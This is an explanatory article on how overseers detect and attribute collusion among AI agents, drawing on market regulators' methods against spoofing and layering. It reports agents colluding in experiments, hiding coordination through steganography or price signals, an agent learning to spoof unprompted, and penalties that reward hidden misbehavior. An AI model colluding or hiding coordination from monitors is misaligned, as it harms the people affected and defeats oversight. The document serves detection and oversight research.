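# Detecting and attributing coordinated misbehavior among AI agents that share an environment

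## What coordinated misbehavior among AI agents is

Coordinated misbehavior among AI agents is conduct by two or more AI systems that together produces an outcome forbidden by the rules or by the systems' operators. It can occur wherever AI systems share a market, a workplace or a computer network. It is difficult to detect because each system's record can look acceptable when read separately. Economists, computer security researchers and AI safety researchers work on the problem, and they borrow methods from regulators who police human cartels.

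In a hypothetical case, three wholesalers sell surgical gloves to hospitals through one online marketplace, and each uses an AI system to set its prices. The marketplace lets sellers charge what they like as long as they set prices independently. Every morning, each system checks its stock, its costs and the prices on display, then enters a new price with a short reason, such as low stock, a higher supplier price or no change in the other sellers' prices. A compliance officer who reads any one system's log finds nothing to object to. Over four months, though, the price hospitals pay for a box of gloves rises from $8 to $12, while the wholesalers' costs rise by 50 cents.

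All three wholesalers use the same *model*, a trained AI system that can run as many copies at once. Each running copy, with its task, tools and ability to act, is an *agent*. The company that trained the model is the *developer*, and the wholesalers, who run the agents and set their tasks, are the *operators*. The marketplace is the *environment*, where one agent's actions affect the others. The company that runs the marketplace is the *overseer*, which has to detect misbehavior. In other settings, the overseer might be a regulator or a single operator with many agents.

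*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in such settings "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It also makes the stronger claim that even an overseer who can read every message may be unable to tell coordination from ordinary traffic. This is the worst case, in which agents hide their coordination well, and much of what researchers have observed so far is clumsier.

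### Coordinated misbehavior and collusion

Collusion is narrower than coordinated misbehavior, because the agents must also pursue a shared aim against the rules or against someone else's interests. Definitions differ on what else it requires. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual economic definition, a coordinated departure from the rules that gains its participants an advantage at others' expense. The definition in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) requires only that agents coordinate in ways that depart from the system designer's intended rules. That paper also coined the term "secret collusion" for agents that collude through steganography, hiding a second message inside one that looks innocuous.

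Coordinated misbehavior is hard to define mainly because lawyers and economists often treat collusion as intentional, and it is unclear what an AI agent intends. Motwani and colleagues argue that an overseer does not need to settle this question. Suppose training scores an agent on its main goal and subtracts points if someone catches it breaking a rule. Honest work earns 10 points, collusion that the overseer notices earns 8 (14 minus a penalty of 6), and secret collusion earns 14. Training that favors high scores will push the agent toward secret collusion, whether or not it has anything like a wish to deceive. The argument assumes that the penalty applies only to collusion that someone catches, as is true of most penalties.

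Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) removed secrecy and intention from the definition of collusion, but still required the colluders to benefit and a victim to lose. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) also drop the agents' interests, objecting that nobody knows whether language models have coherent interests to benefit. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack harmed an outsider and left no agent worse off or obviously better off. Their definition has three parts: the members of a group communicate, if only through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions; they take harmful actions; and the communication causes those actions, meaning the agents would have acted differently without it.

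An overseer can check the causal part of the definition only by rerunning the episode with a message removed, which is often impossible. Rose and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition that requires communication and harmful action but not causation. This version is usable, but it also covers agents that communicated and then did harm for unrelated reasons.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, go by results. Let *F* measure how well the whole system does the task its operators set. A coalition of at least two agents counts as collusive when

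*F*(normal operation) − *F*(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a shortfall that the auditor picks in advance. An auditor can compute this without reading a word of the agents' conversation. But two incompetent agents could produce the same shortfall, so the number needs evidence of coordination beside it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but get in each other's way. The report describes an experiment with two driving models, one trained to yield to emergency vehicles by pulling right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. In *conflict*, agents with different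 goals reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, as when they exhaust a shared fishery. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, but not collusion, since more capable agents may be better at it.

### Four ways a joint harm can arise

The glove prices could have risen because the three agents agreed to raise them, because the agents learned to coordinate without messages, because one person directed all three, or without any coordination. The hospitals' bills would be the same in each case, but the evidence would differ.

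If the agents agreed by message, there is a written record, such as a proposal to hold the price at $12 and a reply, followed by matching price changes. Agents can discuss such plans openly. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, agents instructed to favor their own pair wrote to each other about steering the others toward the heavy work. But an overseer needs to check both messages and actions, because either can show collusion that the other doesn't. The same researchers found agents that planned collusion in writing and then often chose innocent actions, which they call "collusion on paper". They also describe hidden collusion, which shows in the actions but not in the conversation. If the agents used steganography, the messages may reveal nothing, and the overseer has to rely on the actions or the model's inner workings.

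Agents can also coordinate by responding to one another's moves, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Suppose each wholesaler earns $100 a day at the high price. An agent that undercuts the other two takes most of the orders and earns $250 that day. If the others then cut their prices for ten days, everyone earns $60 a day, and the undercutter makes $850 over the eleven days instead of $1,100. An agent that has learned this will keep its price high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which firms pass up a profitable price cut because it could start a price war.

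Simple programs can learn to coordinate by trial and error. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs given only the history of the game settled on prices above the competitive level, punished a rival's price cut, and then returned to the high price. According to *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, advanced AI systems told to maximize profit may learn to coordinate even though no human intends it. German retail gasoline provides some evidence from a real market. Margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software but not where only one had, which suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered.

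Tacit collusion leaves behind a pattern of reactions. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) stresses that collusion depends on how agents would respond to one another, while most studies of language-model agents report only final prices. A $12 box of gloves is therefore weak evidence of collusion. A price cut that the other agents punish and then forgive would be much stronger evidence, but if no agent ever cuts its price, the overseer may never see the punishment. Hammond and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between messages and moves will apply to AI agents, whose communication can look very different from ours. For instance, an agent could signal with the last digit of a price.

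A human director can also coordinate the agents. For example, one person might own all three wholesalers and tell each agent separately to hold its price at $12. The agents need not communicate, watch each other or know that the others exist. Financial regulators are familiar with a version of this, in which one trader spreads deceptive orders over several accounts (*spoofing*, or *layering* when the orders sit at successive prices). The director can also be an agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that splits a harmful task and sends each piece to a different agent, so that the harm is visible only when the records are read together. In these cases, the decisive evidence is common ownership, matching instructions, shared payment details or the director's own log. A platform that hosts only some of the agents may have none of this evidence.

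Finally, the agents may have caused the harm with no shared aim. A glove shortage could have led three copies of one model, given similar data, to set the same price on the same morning. Their choices would be closely correlated through this common cause, without any agent influencing another. Agents' reactions to each other can also escalate without benefiting anyone. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Hammond and colleagues cite this among their examples of collusion, but it is hard to see what either seller stood to gain. A more serious example is the overuse of shared resources. In GovSim, a benchmark that tested 15 language models on tasks such as fishing from a common lake, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases.

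Harm from several agents can add up without any coordination among them. In such cases, each agent's conduct makes sense given its own task and data, and it either would stay the same if the others' conduct changed or responds to the others in a way that sustains no common gain. The evidence is partly negative because it includes the absence of such a dependence or gain. This kind of harm is neither collusion nor coordinated misbehavior. Agents that agree by message or collude tacitly engage in both. Agents directed by a person also misbehave in coordination, but the shared aim may exist only in that person's mind.

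### Detection and attribution

Detection asks whether a group acted together. *Attribution* asks which agents and which people or firms brought about the outcome, and to what degree.

A detector can determine whether agents are colluding without identifying which ones. Rose and colleagues frame detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that no group colludes or that at least one does. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 26 for five agents and more than a million for twenty. Evidence strong enough to reject "no group colludes" may still fit thousands of these groups about equally well.

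Correctly identifying the members of a group still leaves most of attribution to be done. If the marketplace establishes that all three glove agents punish price cuts, it still has to find out whether one agent taught the others, whether the operators knew, and whether the developer's training made the behavior likely. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but that tracing an agent's conduct to particular training episodes is extraordinarily hard. An operator can also copy, alter or restart an agent very easily, so the agent that set the price may no longer exist in the same form when the inquiry takes place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute that accountability becomes hard to trace. The OECD, an intergovernmental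 economic organization, also expects agents whose conduct resembles market coordination to complicate attribution.

The opposite failure also happens, when the marketplace's logs show exactly which agent raised which price and what each increase cost the hospitals, but not whether the agents coordinated or just reacted to a shortage. Some accounts of responsibility do not require coordination. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which factories dump a pollutant into three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if it receives too much. An agent counts as responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the deaths. If one agent directs every factory, it alone is responsible, but under some ways of dividing the decisions, two agents are. This kind of attribution may be enough for an overseer who wants to compensate the hospitals, but proving a cartel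 also requires evidence of coordination.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each group of agents a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, and *recall* is the share of real cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

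In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents. The simulations included 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without any. They scored each one before the committee voted and allowed false alarms in 1% of the episodes without an attempt, or 19 alarms. The table compares two of the detectors. Both are *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes. Rose and colleagues' probe learned from colluders and honest agents. The "choice probe" learned from agents that were free to join a collusion or refuse.

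| | Choice probe | Rose and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion attempts flagged, of 1,000 | 450 | 70 |
| Collusion attempts missed | 550 | 930 |
| Innocent episodes flagged, of 1,900 | 19 | 19 |
| Recall | 45% | 7% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 |

*AUROC*, in the last row, is the chance that a detector scores a random attempt at misbehavior above a random innocent episode. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Researchers like AUROC because it requires no choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it is. An AUROC of 0.91 means that attempts outscore 91% of innocent episodes on average. To raise an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate, an attempt has to outscore about 99% of them. An attempt that outscores 95% raises no alarm at that threshold, yet it adds almost as much to the AUROC as a perfect score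 would. A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can therefore miss more than half of the attempts at that threshold.

A 1% false-alarm rate may also be too high when collusion is rare. Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 groups of agents, of which 100 collude. The choice probe would catch 45 of the 100 and flag 999 innocent groups, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The platform would want a much lower false-alarm rate, and measuring one requires many innocent cases. At a rate of 0.1%, even the larger set of 3,894 innocent episodes that Mohsin and Rahman assembled would produce only about four false alarms, so one more or fewer would change the estimate by a quarter.

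## How market regulators detect spoofing, layering and collusion across accounts

Financial regulators, like overseers of AI agents, have to find rare offenses among mostly innocent activity. Exchanges let traders cancel an order any time before it is filled, and fast traders cancel most of theirs, so a spoofer's cancellations don't stand out on their own. Regulators identify them by their size, their timing and their relation to other trades, which may be in a different account.

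### How spoofing and layering work

An *order book* is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Most entries are *limit orders*, instructions to trade a certain quantity at a stated price or better. The highest price that any buyer offers is the *best bid*, and the lowest price that any seller will take is the *best offer*. Traders and their programs use the book to help predict price changes. If far more shares are for sale than buyers want, the price will probably fall, so buyers lower their bids and sellers lower their offers.

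A spoofer creates that impression on purpose. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small buy order at $3.00, then large sell orders at $3.04, $3.03 and so on, until the market seems full of sellers. Other traders lower their prices, and one of them sells at $3.00. The trader cancels the large orders within milliseconds, then runs the scheme in reverse to sell the corn at $3.10. This is also layering, because the large orders sit at successive prices.

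Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the US Commodity Exchange Act, which Congress added in 2010, bans spoofing and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A prosecutor has to prove that the trader already meant to cancel when placing the order. Some lawful orders also tend to be canceled. For instance, a fill-or-kill order is canceled unless it trades in full at once, but the trader who places it wants it to trade.

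The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, puts more weight on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The trader can answer by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. An annex to the regulation lists indicators that firms and regulators must take into account, although none of them proves manipulation by itself. They include:

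- orders or trades that make up a large share of the day's volume, or that move the price when they come from someone with a large position
- trades that leave the real owner unchanged
- positions that reverse within a short period
- bursts of trading that move a price, which then moves back
- orders that change the best bid or offer, or the visible depth of the book, and disappear before anyone trades with them
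- trading around the moment when an exchange calculates a reference price.

### What the order record shows

Surveillance teams quantify these indicators. The *cancellation rate* is the fraction of orders that a trader cancels, and the *order lifetime* is how long an order stays in the book. The *order-to-trade ratio* compares the average size of a trader's orders with that of the resulting trades, though some exchanges compare the number of orders with the number of trades. *Imbalance* compares the number of shares in a trader's buy orders with the number in their sell orders. Analysts also check for trades on the opposite side from the canceled orders, such as a purchase just before the trader cancels a stack of sell orders.

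The prosecution of Michael Coscia, a US futures trader, depended heavily on these numbers. In 2011, Coscia commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In one round of copper trading, a program offered five contracts for sale just above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices until the five contracts sold. It then placed sell orders for 184 contracts, which helped it buy five contracts back at a lower price, and canceled the sell orders immediately afterward. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated it tens of thousands of times in ten weeks and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

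The table gives the main order statistics from the trial, as Ripple reports them.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of Coscia's small orders |
| Share that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of Coscia's small orders |
| Share open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
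| Order-to-trade ratio | 1,592% (all orders) | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Comparing Coscia's orders with each other was more revealing than comparing his overall cancellation rate with the market's. He argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible separated his cancellations from theirs. That is a fair objection to using the overall rate, since 99.9% is hardly alarming where 98% is normal. But it doesn't explain why his small orders were hundreds of times more likely to trade than his large ones on the Chicago exchange. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

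The jury also heard how the programs worked. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". The programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once any part of a large order traded, or once the small order had traded in full. A trader who wanted the large orders to trade would have had no reason for the last two rules. The jury convicted Coscia, he was sentenced to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Judge Ripple wrote that no single piece of such evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that together it was enough.

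Bradley's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* (2023), a law firm's review of later prosecutions, lists similar evidence. Courts consider how briefly large orders stayed in the book and how the trader's orders compared in size with the trades. To assess intent, they also consider whether the trader had taken compliance training or knew the exchange's rules against spoofing.

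### A scheme across two accounts

Coscia placed both the large and the small orders himself, so an analyst could compare them directly. A more careful spoofer would split them between accounts. Suppose the best bid for a stock is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.06. Over two seconds, account 1 places five orders to sell 1,000 shares each, at $20.10, $20.09, $20.08, $20.07 and $20.06. Other traders see 5,000 more shares for sale and lower their prices. One second later, account 2 buys 500 shares from one of them at $19.98. Account 1 then cancels all five orders, and the price recovers.

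| | Account 1 alone | Account 2 alone | Both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 5 to sell, 5,000 shares | 1 to buy, 500 shares | 5 to sell, 1 to buy |
| Shares traded | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Cancellation rate | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Order-to-trade ratio | none, as nothing traded | 100% | 183% |
| Imbalance, sell to buy | sell orders only | buy orders only | 10 to 1 |
| Gain from the lower price | none | $40 | $40 |

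Viewed alone, account 1 looks like a seller who changed their mind and made no money, and account 2 looks like a buyer who got a good price. Together, the records show that account 1 placed a large block of sell orders, account 2 bought at the price those orders depressed, and account 1 cancelled the orders as soon as the purchase was complete. The $40 gain from buying 500 shares at 8 cents below the original offer also provides the motive that account 1 seemed to lack.

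When the accounts are combined, only the imbalance and the sequence of events stand out. The joint cancellation rate is lower than account 1's own, and the joint order-to-trade ratio of 183% is within the range given at Coscia's trial for ordinary traders.

Even so, account 2 could belong to a stranger who likes to buy when prices dip. Counting how often account 2 buys while account 1's sell orders are in the book helps to settle this. Suppose those orders are there for 2% of the trading day and account 2 makes 50 purchases. If the timing of the purchases had nothing to do with account 1's orders, about one would fall within that 2%. Forty would be very suspicious but not conclusive, because a dip-buyer would be drawn to the dips that account 1 causes. An investigator should therefore check whether account 2 also buys at dips that account 1 had no part in, as a genuine dip-buyer would.

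### How investigators link accounts

The most direct link between two accounts is a common owner. Brokers have to identify their customers, so an investigator can compare names, company directors and the bank accounts that receive the profits. But the registered owner may be a relative or a shell company holding the account for someone else, so investigators also look for whoever pays the costs and gives the orders.

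Regulators can also link accounts that share a postal address or telephone number, or that log in from the same internet address or device. None of these links is decisive, because colleagues in one office can share an internet connection, and one person can use several devices or hide their location.

Some accounts are linked by design. A trading firm can hold a *master account* at a broker and give each of its traders a sub-account. Nasdaq (2019) warned that traders under one master account can trade on both sides of the market to manipulate a stock's price. The exchange may see only the broker's identifier, and the broker may know little about the people using the sub-accounts.

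Trades can also reveal a link between accounts. The accounts may start and stop trading together, take opposite sides in the same stocks, or repeatedly trade with each other when many other partners are available. Timing and matched trades are useful evidence because a manipulator cannot easily hide them without abandoning the scheme. But accounts that follow the same news or use the same software will also behave alike.

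Matched trades are the main evidence of a *wash trade*, in which one person is in effect both buyer and seller. Suppose two accounts with one owner trade the same 1,000 shares between them ten times. The exchange records a volume of 10,000 shares, and other traders may conclude that the stock is in demand, although the owner's holding hasn't changed. An investigator who knows who owns the accounts can easily recognize a wash trade, but must still determine whether it was deliberate, since two programs at one large firm can trade with each other by accident. Many exchanges offer a setting that blocks such trades.

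In a *prearranged trade*, two different people agree on the terms privately and then enter matching orders, so checking for common ownership won't reveal it. An investigator first looks for orders of the same size and price that arrive almost simultaneously, especially in a thinly traded market, where a stranger is unlikely to have placed the matching order. The investigator then looks for messages between the parties. US law bans wash sales and "accommodation trades" in futures. Ripple notes that the statute defines spoofing but leaves the meaning of "wash sale" to outside sources.

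### SEC v. Lek Securities and Avalon

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) long case against Avalon, a trading firm based in Kyiv, shows how these methods work in practice. Avalon's traders, most of them in Eastern Europe and Asia, used sub-accounts within its master account at Lek Securities, a New York broker. The SEC sued Avalon, Lek and three individuals in 2017. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2017), Avalon's documents named Nathan Fayyer as its sole owner, but Sergey Pustelnik secretly shared control. Pustelnik received part of the profits, used a company credit card and kept Avalon's server at home. For almost four years, he was also a registered representative at Lek, where he handled Avalon's account.

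The complaint gives an example from July 20, 2015, in shares of the retailer Cabela's. An Avalon trader placed 16 buy orders for 3,500 shares in 21 seconds, at generally rising prices, and only 100 of those shares traded. The trader sold 1,400 shares at $51.23, 14 cents above the earlier best bid, and canceled the remaining orders. The trader then placed 13 sell orders to push the price down and bought the 1,400 shares back at an average of $51.05. Avalon made about $230 in a minute.

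Lek was first alerted in July 2012, when another broker told it that FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, had flagged some of Lek's orders as potentially manipulative. FINRA contacted Lek directly in September. In July 2013, the Bats exchange reported 1,700 instances of layering in two days. Bats had noticed many orders that appeared on one side of the market and vanished once the price had moved. It then checked trades across exchanges and found Lek's registration number on the side that profited. In November, the Direct Edge exchange warned that Avalon seemed to place some trades through Lek and related ones through other brokers. If so, neither Lek nor any one exchange would have had a full record of the scheme.

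In February 2013, Lek introduced a program meant to block layering. It compared the number of a trader's buy and sell orders and blocked new orders when the difference reached 10. The SEC alleged that the program worked only if the trader had already placed the order they wanted filled, so an Avalon trader could avoid it by placing the deceptive orders first. Within a week, Lek raised Avalon's limit from 10 to 100. The layering continued until at least September 2016, more than four years after the first alert.

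Proving the case required a search of almost six years of Avalon's orders. In a 2019 opinion on the expert evidence, the Southern District of New York describes how Terrence Hendershott, the SEC's expert on layering, did it. Hendershott called the side with the deceptive orders "Loud" and the side where the trader wanted to trade "Quiet". He then looked for groups of orders that met all of these conditions:

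- The trader placed both buy and sell orders in a single stock.
- Every order in the group traded or ended in cancellation within 60 seconds.
- The Loud side had at least twice as many orders as the Quiet side, and twice as many shares.
- At least three times as many shares traded on the Quiet side as on the Loud side.
- No Loud order came more than one second after the last trade or cancellation on the Quiet side.

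About 2 million groups met the first three conditions, and 675,504 met all five. They made up less than 5% of Avalon's trading volume but more than 45% of its trading revenue, over $21 million. Accounts 1 and 2 in the worked example would also have met all five conditions if Hendershott had treated them as one trader. Neither account placed both buy and sell orders, so the search would have discarded them if it had treated them separately. Even a careful search for layering therefore depends on linking the accounts first.

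Hendershott then tested whether the 675,504 groups could be honest *market making*, in which a trader offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the price difference. Market makers usually try to reduce their positions, but when Avalon's trader held shares, the buy side was the Loud side 88% of the time. Avalon also canceled 85% of its Loud orders within three seconds of the last trade or cancellation on the Quiet side.

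For a subset of 87,000 groups, Hendershott also compared prices at the start with prices at the time of the Quiet trades. The price had risen in 62% of groups when the Loud orders were purchases and fallen in 64% when they were sales, compared with the 50% Hendershott expected by chance. Some of this excess could arise even if the Loud orders had no effect. A sell order above the market price trades only if the price rises, so groups that contain such a sale would show more rises than falls anyway. Hendershott's comparison of profits partly avoids this problem. Measured against prices five minutes later, the Quiet trades made money on average and the few Loud trades lost money, so the Loud orders made little sense by themselves.

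The defense experts objected that none of this proved intent. David Ross pointed out that no statute or peer-reviewed article supports the two-to-one and three-to-one ratios, and that a ratio of ten to one would have left far fewer groups. Over seven months in 2016, FINRA had flagged only a fifth as many. Ross also calculated that the Loud orders stayed in the book for 10 seconds on average and that more than half were at or better than the best price, so other traders could have accepted them. Another defense expert, Alan Grigoletto, argued that a trader who places an order promises only to honor it while it stands, and implies nothing about what they hope will happen.

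These are reasonable criticisms of the count. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer cases and probably fewer mistakes. But the criticisms explain the pattern of profits less well, and the court allowed Hendershott to testify. The federal appeals court that upheld Coscia's conviction has since taken the opposite view to Grigoletto's. A note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, reports that the court held that a spoofer misrepresents "an intent to trade".

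The SEC also had direct evidence of intent. According to its complaint, a man who soon afterward led a group of Avalon traders had emailed Lek's chief executive an explanation of layering, including the plan to place hundreds of orders to push the price and then cancel them. Fayyer told a prospective trader that Avalon was "one of the very few places that still allow layering". Avalon charged more for layering, so it had to track which traders were doing it.

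The court entered final judgments against the broker and its chief executive in October 2019, ending their part in the case. On November 12, after a three-week trial, a jury found Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik liable for layering and for a second scheme that moved stock prices to profit from options. The SEC (2019) put the illicit profit from the two schemes at more than $25 million. The court ordered each of the three to pay a $7.5 million penalty. An appeals court affirmed the judgment in June 2022, almost ten years after the first alert.

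### AI agents as traders

Coscia and Avalon's traders spoofed deliberately, but a program that learns by trial and error could arrive at the same strategy without anyone planning it. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tested this in a simulated stock market. Byrd first added a trader programmed to spoof and trained a classifier to recognize its behavior. He then replaced that trader with an agent that learned to maximize profit, and the agent learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd used the classifier to lower the agent's reward for behavior that resembled spoofing, the agent learned to avoid it and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

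The experiment shows that spoofing can result from an ordinary instruction to make money. It predates today's language-model agents and took place in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often trading agents spoof in real markets. Byrd's penalty applies only to what the classifier catches, so it could also encourage agents to hide their spoofing, as in the earlier example of secret collusion.

Since then, financial firms have begun to use agents widely, though mostly with limited powers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

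The Bank of England's public position has changed as adoption has grown. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, said that trading algorithms need human oversight and a kill switch, and that managers are responsible for any harm done by the algorithms they use (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

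Most other official statements in 2026 were about agents that act alike without colluding. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* also quotes her view that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that a human probably can't approve every action. Members of the Bank's AI advisory group discussed in February whether agents may act too quickly for safeguards such as kill switches, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee said that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even when each agent works as intended.

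Research into such common reactions could also help to detect collusion, because they are the main innocent explanation for behavior that looks like collusion. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The project, a joint effort with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare the agents with simpler rule-based traders and try to identify what makes their behavior correlated. If the simulation shows how often independent agents sell at the same moment, regulators will have a better idea of when simultaneous selling is suspicious.

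### What carries over to AI agents

Market regulators have four advantages: a defined offense, lasting identities, a complete order record and a test of intent. Idowu and colleagues examine how far methods against human collusion can transfer to AI agents. Their conceptual paper covers all four points but doesn't test its proposals by experiment.

An overseer has a defined offense to look for only where a rule forbids the behavior. Bans on spoofing still apply in a market where AI agents trade, and the glove marketplace in the earlier example clearly requires its sellers to set prices independently. In a workplace, however, an operator may want its agents to share information and divide up tasks, and may never have specified which kinds of cooperation it forbids. Idowu and colleagues call this the "boundary problem". They add that in new uses of AI, nobody may know what independent behavior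 looks like. An overseer would then have nothing to compare a suspicious pattern with, whereas Hendershott could compare Avalon with market makers.

Intent is the hardest test to transfer to AI agents. Coscia's programs had explicit rules for canceling orders, and their designer could testify about why the rules were there. A language model has no such rules for an investigator to read, and Byrd's agent learned to spoof without being asked to. An operator's instructions can still be good evidence of what the operator wanted. The EU's emphasis on false signals is easier to apply to the agent itself than the US requirement to prove a plan to cancel, because an overseer can check an order's effect without deciding what the agent meant.

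Regulators also learn about intent from insiders. Under *leniency* programs, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rewards for agents that report collusion, with larger rewards for earlier reports. They warn that agents could undermine such a scheme by filing false reports against competitors or taking turns to collude and confess. They add that an agent that has learned to collude by trial and error may have no internal representation of collusion to report.

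An AI agent doesn't come with a lasting identity, but an overseer can give it one. Avalon's traders could open new sub-accounts, but Fayyer and Pustelnik remained the same people, and the SEC could pursue them. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could change 1% of a model's parameters and present it as a new model with a clean reputation. No accepted standard determines when a modified agent counts as a new one. A platform can reduce this problem by tying each agent to a verified person or firm, so that a new version inherits the old one's history. In its assessment, the Financial Policy Committee similarly says that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

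The overseer's biggest advantage may be a complete record. US regulators had to build the Consolidated Audit Trail to follow orders across exchanges and brokers. A company that runs all its agents on one platform can record their actions, their messages and what they write to shared memory, whereas market regulators rarely see traders' communications in full. But the company can't record what agents do outside the platform. If two glove sellers' agents coordinate through an outside messaging service, the marketplace's operator will see only the prices, just as Lek could see only the trading Avalon did through Lek.

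## Recording which agent did what

The SEC could search almost six years of Avalon's orders because brokers and exchanges had kept them. An overseer of AI agents has to set up similar record-keeping before anything goes wrong, since much of what an agent reads and does is lost unless somebody saves it.

### The minimum record

To reconstruct an action later, an overseer needs at least seven pieces of information about it. The table gives an example from the glove marketplace.

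| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Copy 412, started at 6:00 that morning | Which running copy acted? |
| Model version | The developer's version number, plus the agent's instructions | Would other copies have done the same? |
| Operator | Wholesaler B | Who set the task? |
| Time | 9:02:14 | What had already happened? |
| Inputs relied on | A supplier's notice of higher prices | What was the agent responding to? |
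| Action | Raised the price from $10.00 to $10.50 | What did it do? |
| Effect | New price on display at 9:02:15 | What changed as a result? |

Suppose the marketplace leaves the inputs out of its records. The records still show that the supplier sent its notice at 8:55, that wholesaler A's agent raised its price to $10.50 at 9:00, and that wholesaler B's agent did the same at 9:02. But the other six fields are consistent with B's agent responding either to the supplier or to A. B's agent gave "higher supplier price" as its reason, but it could have written that in either case. The marketplace can't find out by rerunning the agent, because nobody knows what information to give it.

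With the inputs on record, the marketplace may find that B's agent never read A's price that morning, which would rule out a direct response to it. If the agent read both A's price and the notice, the record can't show which one led it to raise its own price. But the marketplace can use the recorded inputs to rerun the episode without A's price and see whether the agent still raises its own.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

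US regulators have spent more than a decade building a record like this for stocks and options. They sent brokers paper questionnaires called "blue sheets" until an electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s. The electronic system is still in use, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) notes that it covers only completed trades, so it omits the cancellations that reveal spoofing. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which also covers orders. They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024.

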